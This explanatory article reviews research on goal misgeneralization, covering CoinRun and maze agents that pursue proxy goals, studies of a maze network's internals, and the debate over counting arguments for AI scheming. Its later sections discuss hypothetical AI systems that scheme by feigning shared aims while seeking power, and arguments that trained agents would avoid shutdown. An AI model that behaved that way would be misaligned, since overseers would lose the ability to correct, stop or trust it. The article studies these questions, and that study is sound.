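# What goal misgeneralization research implies for predicting the goals training instills

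## The 2022 experiments: capable agents that pursued the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Two groups demonstrated this in 2022 papers. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who had posted their first results online in 2021, worked with agents that play simple video games. The other group was a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind. This matters because developers shape AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour, and they can reward only what a system does in the situations that training contains. They don't know what goal it will pursue in other situations until they test it there or find a way to predict it.

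The usual illustration comes from a game called CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the term with it.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Software generates a new layout for each level, so memorizing a route does not help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to a numerical reward become more likely. The resulting network, called the agent's policy, takes the screen image as input and outputs the next move. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned nothing. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in all of them the coin lay at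 the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the agent behaved as if its goal were to move right. A goal like this, which was correlated with the intended goal during training, is called a proxy goal.

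The CoinRun agents trained only on what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls "non-distinguishing" levels. On these levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. On a distinguishing level, such as one with the coin halfway along, the two goals require different behaviour.

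Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several goals equally well and so do not determine which one the agent learns. The outcome then depends in large part on inductive bias, the tendency of a given architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data just as well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn than recognizing and approaching a coin.

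### Two solutions with the same score

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) puts the same idea in a form that applies to any learning system. It describes training as a search for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that score well on the training data. Suppose two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but lead to different behaviour in the test situations. Which one training finds depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Because both score well, the training scores don't show when training has found the wrong one.

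Their smallest example needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. She once chose a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over one-stop flights priced at 4 (night) and 8 (day). Another time she chose a non-stop night flight priced at 8 over one-stop flights priced at 5 (night) and 7 (day). Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. With those weights, the flight she took in the first case scores −10, and the other two score −12 and −13. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices, scoring the first three flights 9, 1 and 3. An assistant with those weights has wrongly learned that Alice likes expensive night flights. The mistake doesn't show in her two past choices, but if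 two flights differ only in price, the assistant will pick the more expensive one.

The assistant's training data contain no error, so its failure is goal misgeneralization rather than the older problem of a faulty reward. When designers reward the wrong thing, a system can behave badly and still score highly, which is called specification gaming. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on the same reward it was trained on when the coin is moved.

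Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from faulty feedback when the feedback is messier. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the model mostly saw innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would make the feedback the problem. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

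Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of competence, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent that fails because the contrast of its image is changed. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing, while an agent that has lost its competence usually achieves little, good or bad.

How can an observer tell that an agent is pursuing a wrong goal, and is not just malfunctioning in some orderly-looking way? Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did in one episode, and compute its probability under two hypotheses:

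- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), where the sum runs over possible goals R, each with a prior probability η(R). This is the hypothesis that the policy pursues some goal.
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d), where the sum runs over "devices" d, fixed rules that map what the policy sees to an action. This is the hypothesis that it pursues none.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) there. The researchers tested this definition on scripted policies in a 20-by-20 grid. For a policy that walked to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so it was almost certainly pursuing a goal. For a policy that followed one memorized path and moved at random when off it, the figures were 72 and 69, so the probability that it was pursuing a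 goal was about 7%. The test therefore classifies clear-cut cases correctly, but it requires a list of candidate goals and quickly becomes infeasible to compute in complex environments. For this reason, the claims about the trained game-playing agents rest on observed behaviour.

Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing well at that goal, even if the network doesn't represent the goal internally. They also require the model to still be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task there. Below, "goal" has this behavioural sense.

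### Coins, cheese and keys

The failure in CoinRun was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often at test, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped further. The experiment first appeared in a 2021 forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A commenter, adamShimi, read the plotted results as showing a threefold cut in failures at 2%. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose.

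Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reproduced the basic result with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory, which the Cambridge agents lacked. They averaged over ten training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes. Their agent also learned to run to the end of the level. As a slightly different remedy, they let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level at test.

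The groups' results differ on whether the agent ignored the coin entirely. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their original agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it picked up coins only by running into them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have. "Ignores the coin" is therefore a fair summary, though perhaps not an exact one for Langosco and colleagues' agent.

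The agent might have learned to seek out the end wall rather than to move right, because the coin had always lain next to that wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through it every time it got there (n=114) and kept going right.

The same test showed that the agent's actor and critic had learned different targets. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images, its estimates rose towards the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor did not stop at the wall, as it would have if it had followed those estimates. Both had learned from the same levels and the same reward, and neither had the coin as its target.

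An earlier study of a CoinRun agent's internals might have led an observer to expect the agent to pursue the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced which objects on the screen raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its success. On ordinary levels, one feature detected coins and raised the estimate. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network misclassified as a coin raised it from 95% to 98%. Yet when jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, this agent also ran past it, and the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Jacob Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent "is best described as trying to get to the end of the level". He added that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one his agent had trained on, so they were less familiar to it than the experimenters had realized. Even so, it is hard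 to infer an agent's goal from its internals by looking only at levels like those in training.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a maze. They trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and when the cheese appeared elsewhere at test, the agent still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, using a larger region in each run. Performance with the cheese placed at random improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer reliably earned reward even in training. A little variety in training was enough in CoinRun, but the maze shows that this depends on what varies and by how much. A 2023 study examined an agent of this kind more closely.

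In both games the agent had preferred a position or direction to an object. To rule out position, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so it followed colour over shape. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem also followed colour when offered a yellow star and a red gem. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since a reward for reaching yellow lines could be meant to teach either the colour or the shape. The result is useful because the training data didn't favour either feature, so the strong preference must come from the network and the training method.

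In the last of the Cambridge experiments, no proxy matched the reward perfectly. An agent moved through a maze of keys and chests, earned reward only for opening chests, and used up one key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason is that an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys are a more frequent target that still correlates with reward in training.

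### A misleading partner and a surplus of shields

Researchers built most of these set-ups to produce the failure, but DeepMind's best example arose by accident, in a project on how agents learn from one another. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed with each episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot was often present and always visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could follow it and remember the order after the bot left. The agent earned no reward simply for following the bot, though its training included a side task of predicting where the bot was.

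Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the bot from one penalty to the next and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its past reward at every step, so in principle it had enough information to stop following the bot and explore. In training, however, following the partner had never led it wrong. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was another ordinary loss of competence, and it lowered the agent's score much less.

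The second case, Monster Gridworld, shows how the length of training episodes can affect the goal an agent learns. The world is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for meeting a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. Collecting a shield earns no reward. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

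Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely encountered a world without them. In testing, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after destroying the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, they collected shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

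This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun, and the differences matter for prediction. The agents with short episodes were rewarded for eating apples and never for taking shields, so training did contain the information that separates the two goals, but it affected performance too little to matter much. The outcome was also a matter of degree, since these agents took too many shields but still collected apples. Asking which goal an agent has learned can suggest a choice between two answers when its behaviour lies somewhere between them.

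The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had two unknown values, which the computer asks for before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?"

### Describing a goal and forecasting one

These 2022 experiments used systems that were small or are now outdated. A Cambridge agent took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and Gopher is several generations behind current language models. Developers now train their models in several stages, including some designed to shape the models' values. The experiments show that a correct reward does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. They provide little evidence of how often training goes wrong in practice, because the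 researchers built most of the environments to see it go wrong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

The 2022 experiments also describe goals without forecasting them. Langosco and colleagues arrived at the description "move right" by training an agent, moving the coin, observing the agent's behavior, and then removing the wall as an obstacle to rule out a rival explanation. A forecast would have to be made before any of those steps, using only the levels, reward, network and algorithm. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines the task as predicting, from the sequence of training stages an agent goes through, how often it will choose one object over another in environments it has never encountered.

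The 2022 papers explain the agents' goals only after observing their behaviour, and leave prediction to later research. The keys-and-chests experiment comes closest to an exception. Matthew Barnett proposed that environment in 2019, expecting an agent to hoard keys, and the agent did. But he had designed the environment around that proxy, and most training environments aren't built around a mistake someone already expects. In the maze with the coloured objects, studying the training levels alone would have shown only that the agent could learn to pursue either colour or shape. The agents' behaviour did recur across training runs with different random starting values, so chance was not the main influence. Someone who had watched one CoinRun agent could therefore have predicted what the next would do, but this doesn't show that anyone could have named the goal before watching the first.

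## 2023: why the agents chose the goals they did

In 2023, two research groups returned to the Cambridge maze agents to find out what the agents' choices depended on. One examined a single trained network closely, and the other trained more than a thousand new agents on a simpler version of the colour-and-shape experiment and compared them.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese placed at random within the top-right 5×5 squares. By the end of training, the network reached the cheese in nearly every episode. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top-right corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

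The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the agent's starting square at the bottom left to any other square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same, and the researchers call the square where they split the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and no one can tell from the agent's path which of the two it is heading for. The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, which left 5,239.

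Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of these mazes. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to 80% of the runs and tested it on the other 20%. Averaged over ten random splits, it predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
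- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese the longer each distance was. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving out that distance lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. An earlier forum post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, 2023), shows the effect in two mazes. The agent made a four-square detour to get the cheese in one maze, but would not make even a two-square detour in the other, where the cheese was farther from the corner.

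The 82.4% accuracy comes from a model fitted to thousands of the trained agent's own choices, and nobody could have computed it from the training levels and the reward alone. The accuracy does show that the agent's choices follow regularities that carry over to mazes the model was not fitted to, although the model was wrong in more than one maze in six.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so if an agent weighed a fixed value for cheese against a fixed value for the corner, its choice would depend on the number of steps to each. Straight-line distance to the cheese, which can be short even when a wall makes the path long, would have no separate effect. Yet when the researchers controlled for the number of steps, the agent still seemed more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit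 of cheese. On this reading, the agent has several goals, and the context determines which one is active.

The evidence for this effect is thin, and Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner called it weak in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner found that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. According to a footnote, Turner would no longer have made the effect a headline result. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on this network and 12 others, with training regions ranging from 3×3 to 15×15. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three of the networks and had the wrong sign in a fourth. The other two distances had the expected sign in all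 13.

The case for context-dependent goals therefore rests more on the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner, but even that might have a simpler explanation. Grietzer and Turner described a hypothetical agent with a single fixed set of values. It gains a little on every turn from being near the corner and a constant amount from cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this model would predict the trained agent's choices well, but they had not tested it.

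### Inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through its layers, the network holds its intermediate results in 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. They inspected these grids and found eleven channels with positive values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the channels carry only the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' values in one maze with values from another. If the channels carry nothing else, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information that affects behaviour.

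The researchers could steer the agent by setting a single number in channel 55, one of these channels, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese to a spot drew the agent there more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

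It is less certain whether these channels are part of a goal. A reader of the forum post objected that channel 55 might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing this belief was one way to redirect the agent's motivation, because a motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like this one. But a channel that locates the cheese doesn't explain why the agent sometimes walks away from it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later analysis of an agent with several targets, also reports no channels specialised in this way.

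### Predictions made in advance

Turner's team based their predictions on shard theory, which holds that training builds several goals, or "shards", each active in certain contexts, and that people can predict them from what training reinforced and when. In this agent's training, moves towards cheese earned reward when the cheese was near both the agent and the top-right corner. Cheese should therefore attract the agent more strongly in new mazes that resemble those situations.

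The team made part of this forecast from training before they had results. Before the project, Turner proposed one behavioural experiment, which was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for path length. That prediction distinguished shard theory from the standard account, but it is also the effect with the weakest statistical support. The team had also expected the agent's goals to be some combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". They later called this a mistake because the agent's behaviour was more varied.

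Before publishing, Turner invited the public to make predictions too, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), posted under his forum name, TurnTrout. He described the network, the mazes and the training, then asked how the agent would behave with the cheese elsewhere and which features of a maze would affect its behavior. One reader expected the behavior to depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese rather than the distance along the maze's paths. This reader thought the agent might go for cheese within about five squares and otherwise head for the top right. Another reader expected the behavior to depend on the size of the maze. The agent would take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but would go to the top-right region before looking for the cheese in very large ones.

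The first of these readers left out the feature that mattered most, the cheese's distance from the corner. The second came closer, predicting with 75% confidence that the agent would mostly miss cheese in the top-left and bottom-right of very large mazes. A third correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that the agent would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right square.

People could anticipate some of the agent's behaviour, but they had more to go on than the training set-up. Langosco and colleagues had already published how such agents behave, and the first reader had talked to Turner's team about the results. The readers agreed much less about the agent's internal goals. When Turner asked them to divide their credence between a single objective, several context-dependent goals and "something else weirder", one put 60% on several goals and another put 99% on something weirder.

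### Did training select for reward?

In the discussion under the first forum post, Turner concluded that the 5×5 agent had learned several goals, not all of which maximised reward by themselves, rather than a single reward-maximising goal. He contrasted this with a common description of training, in which it selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive bias only breaks ties among them. That description fits an agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square, because going to the corner and going to the cheese then earn the same reward. For the 5×5 agent, going to the corner often misses cheese elsewhere in the region, so if reward had taken strict priority, training should have produced an agent that always went to the cheese.

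Another commenter asked whether anyone held the view Turner was refuting. The commenter argued that if inductive bias only broke ties, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its data, and said they had never seen anyone predict that. Turner had aimed his conclusion at "extremely confident versions" of the view, so he and the commenter may not have disagreed much.

His argument also doesn't resolve the underspecification. An agent that heads for the top right and then goes to any cheese nearby earns full reward in the 5×5 training, just as one that always seeks cheese does. The maze result counts against the assumption that the learned policy must pursue one simple goal that would earn full reward by itself.

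A reader commenting on the statistics post questioned how far the result would generalize, arguing that the mixed behaviour came from a weak agent and a narrow training set, and that modestly improving either would produce an agent that only pursued the cheese. The reader suggested training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that also learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes, and would have bet at even odds that it would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Another suggestion was to keep the original method but let the cheese appear in the bottom-right corner as well, or on 25 squares scattered across the maze.

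Turner replied that the network was not too weak for the task. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese every time in training, and Mini had trained networks that behaved similarly. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 got above 90%, but he thought there was a good chance that scattering the cheese over 25 squares would produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

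Neither of them reported running the DreamerV3 experiment in that discussion. The reader also predicted that the 15×15 agent would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner acknowledged that Langosco and colleagues' results supported this. At the other extreme, Mini and colleagues found that agents trained with the cheese in the top-right 1×1 or 2×2 squares did not pursue it outside the 5×5 corner. The objection is therefore right that more varied training makes the mixed behaviour rarer, but it took a large change in training to do so.

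### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues' other maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in that test. The software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent therefore often could not see the red line to choose it.

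The researchers built a cleaner version with small 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. Training was about 60 times faster, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. They varied the colours of the target line and the background between groups, so agents within a group differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. A competent agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

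The first group of 100 agents differed only in their random seed, and all were trained to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem.

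The way the image encodes colour explains the agents' choices. The agent receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line equally well in training through either the red or the green channel. To an agent that relies on green, a green line looks just like the line it was trained on, but a red line hardly shows up, so the yellow gem is the better match. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

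The researchers checked this with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which was less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

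Another group of agents behaved in a way that Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not expect and could not explain. These agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one color channel, so the agents should have had no arbitrary choice between channels. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each.

These results qualify the impression from 2022 that agents trained in the same way end up with the same goal. On textured backgrounds, most agents made the same choice about the red line, possibly because the textures' own colours made one channel more useful than the other. On black backgrounds, the two channels were more evenly matched and the seed had more influence. Someone who knew how the images encode yellow might have predicted that the agents would differ, but not which goal a particular agent would learn.

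A small sample of agents can also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers suggest that large AI models might have similar outliers, but training such a model hundreds of times to look for them would be infeasible.

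## The dispute over what the results show, 2022 to 2025

In discussing their 2022 experiments, Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks are full of proxies for the training objective, "it may be very hard to predict" what objectives the trained systems will have. But they do expect agents to learn proxies that correlate with the intended goal during training and are easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or because they come up more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

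They also give two conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, so in their view the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They did not measure that bias, and they left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to later work.

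Shah and colleagues are more explicit about the limits of their account, which "only tells us that both possibilities can occur". They expect inductive biases to make either the intended goal or the unintended one much more likely in practice, and they hope that understanding those biases better could help researchers predict the failure and perhaps prevent it. Because they built many of their examples to fail, they also propose a way to estimate how common the failure is. Researchers would vary features at test that never changed during training, and count how many of these changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In their hypothetical example, the unchanging feature is the absence of a pandemic, and an assistant that learned before COVID-19 to book restaurant tables for its user keeps booking them after she asks for video calls.

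*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, the write-up of a summer-school discussion, used CoinRun to examine whether training implicitly selects for simple goals. Much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

### From many possible goals to an unintended one

Pessimists argue that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, and that the training data do not favour any of these goals over the others. They add that most of them would lead to behaviour the designers don't want once circumstances change, so the system will probably end up with an unintended goal.

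Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, they write that an AI might not pursue the goal its developers trained it for "because there are many ways to perform well in training." Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of such things. They write "Who knows!" about what it would pursue if it became much smarter. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, they conclude that the AI would steer towards something that seems pointless and alien to people, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

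CoinRun is an actual case, unlike the barn thought experiment. But it doesn't support the further claim that the learned goal will be alien, since moving right is one of the first alternatives a person would think of.

A more formal version of the argument groups the candidate goals into a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level. It also includes far stranger functions, because a reward function can assign any value to a state that never occurred in training.

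The researchers who defined the set used it to ask whether an agent would accept being shut down in a new situation. As a simplification, they assumed that training picks a goal from the set at random. Their reasoning starts from a goal for which shutting down is the best choice:

1. Swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other new state, one the agent can keep returning to.
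2. The altered goal fits the training data as well as the original did, because neither state occurred in training.
3. An agent that cares enough about the future now does better by staying on, because it can collect the larger reward again and again.

Every state of this kind yields another goal that favours staying on, so most goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Alex Turner, whose team studied the maze agent, objected to the assumption of a random pick. For that agent, the set includes a function that rewards cheese in the training mazes but, in all other mazes, rewards only standing in the bottom-left square. Most functions in the set would send the agent neither to the cheese nor to the top right, so a random pick gives almost no probability to what the agent did. Turner's own forecast was imperfect but much more accurate. He had expected the agent to head for the top-right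 region and look for cheese there, because training had reinforced those moves.

In reply, a proponent of the set agreed that it does not predict how a network will generalize, at least when the new situations share no states with training. The proponent still thought the set could predict a tendency to seek power, since power is useful for most goals. Turner accepted that this follows from the assumptions but denied that trained networks satisfy them. The set therefore describes which goals the training data leave open, and forecasting the learned goal requires a further reason to expect one member over another.

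### The argument against counting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to an argument about scheming that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that a very wide range of goals could motivate an AI to scheme and so to score well in training, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer. Like the pessimistic reading of goal misgeneralization, this is a counting argument, because its conclusion about the probable result of training is based on the number of possible goals.

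Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could in principle give any answer to the rest, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data perfectly. The share of these functions that answers even half of the other problems correctly is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network would almost certainly overfit, getting the training examples right and failing on new ones. But networks trained this way do generalize to new problems.

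Networks usually generalize well even though they can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalized well. Many bad solutions exist near the good ones, but ordinary training rarely finds them.

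According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all outcomes equal probability. The results depend on how you divide the outcomes. If the only options were "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would have a 50% chance. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

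That figure does not follow from their argument, because refuting one reason to expect scheming does not show that scheming is rare. Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the keys-and-chests environment, made a similar point in the discussion of the essay. He agreed that the strict counting argument was very weak, but thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, and that the first networks capable of scheming might do so by default, before anyone has done the equivalent work.

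Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the networks or programs that implement them. One function can correspond to many different programs. Suppose a program has n bits and a certain function needs only k of them. The other n − k bits can take any values, so 2^(n−k) programs compute that function, a share of 2^(−k) of all programs. A function that needs ten fewer bits therefore has about a thousand times as many programs. Simple functions account for most of the programs, so this count correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. It could still predict an unintended goal if such goals are simple or if there are enough of them.

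This repairs the logic of the counting argument, but the argument then needs evidence about real networks. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks, and Turner doubted that anyone could learn much about them from the theory of idealized programs. Once the count gives more weight to simpler goals, its result depends mostly on the weighting, which brings back the question of inductive bias that the 2022 researchers had left open.

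Carlsmith replied that his case did not rest on a strict count. His report also discussed two arguments about the path that training takes, although the variety of possible goals plays some role in those too. He favoured a looser version of the counting argument, in which scheming deserves substantial probability if a great many goals could lead to it and nobody has good reason to think that training avoids them. He compared this to guessing where a man named Bob had dinner in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes can reasonably give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Learning that Bob recently played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses should not change that guess much. Similarly, Carlsmith argued, knowing that networks don't overfit need not much change the probability that they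 scheme.

He agreed that direct evidence of Bob's tastes would outweigh the count. The CoinRun and maze experiments provide some evidence of this kind for small game-playing agents, because they show which of several available goals the agents learned. There is therefore little reason to infer those agents' goals from counting alone.

### CoinRun as evidence for both sides

Belrose and Pope think that goals become easy to predict once people look at the behaviour in the training data instead of searching for a hidden inner goal. In their view, a system trained on behaviour that people would describe as pursuing a goal will tend to behave similarly. They illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, natural selection cannot distinguish between the two. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution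 and training only need to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

Goal misgeneralization, however, concerns behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Reading the CoinRun training data more carefully would not have shown whether "go to the coin" or "move right" would govern the agent's behaviour once the coin moved. Belrose and Pope themselves list it as an open question which patterns become more influential in such situations.

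A later reviewer of the essay used CoinRun to argue against the pessimists, specifically Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there are many ways to perform well in training. The reviewer pointed out that randomizing the coin's position in about 2% of training levels had fixed the problem. In principle, the agent could have learned any of astronomically many bizarre rules that fit those few extra levels, but it learned to go for the coin, presumably because that was simpler.

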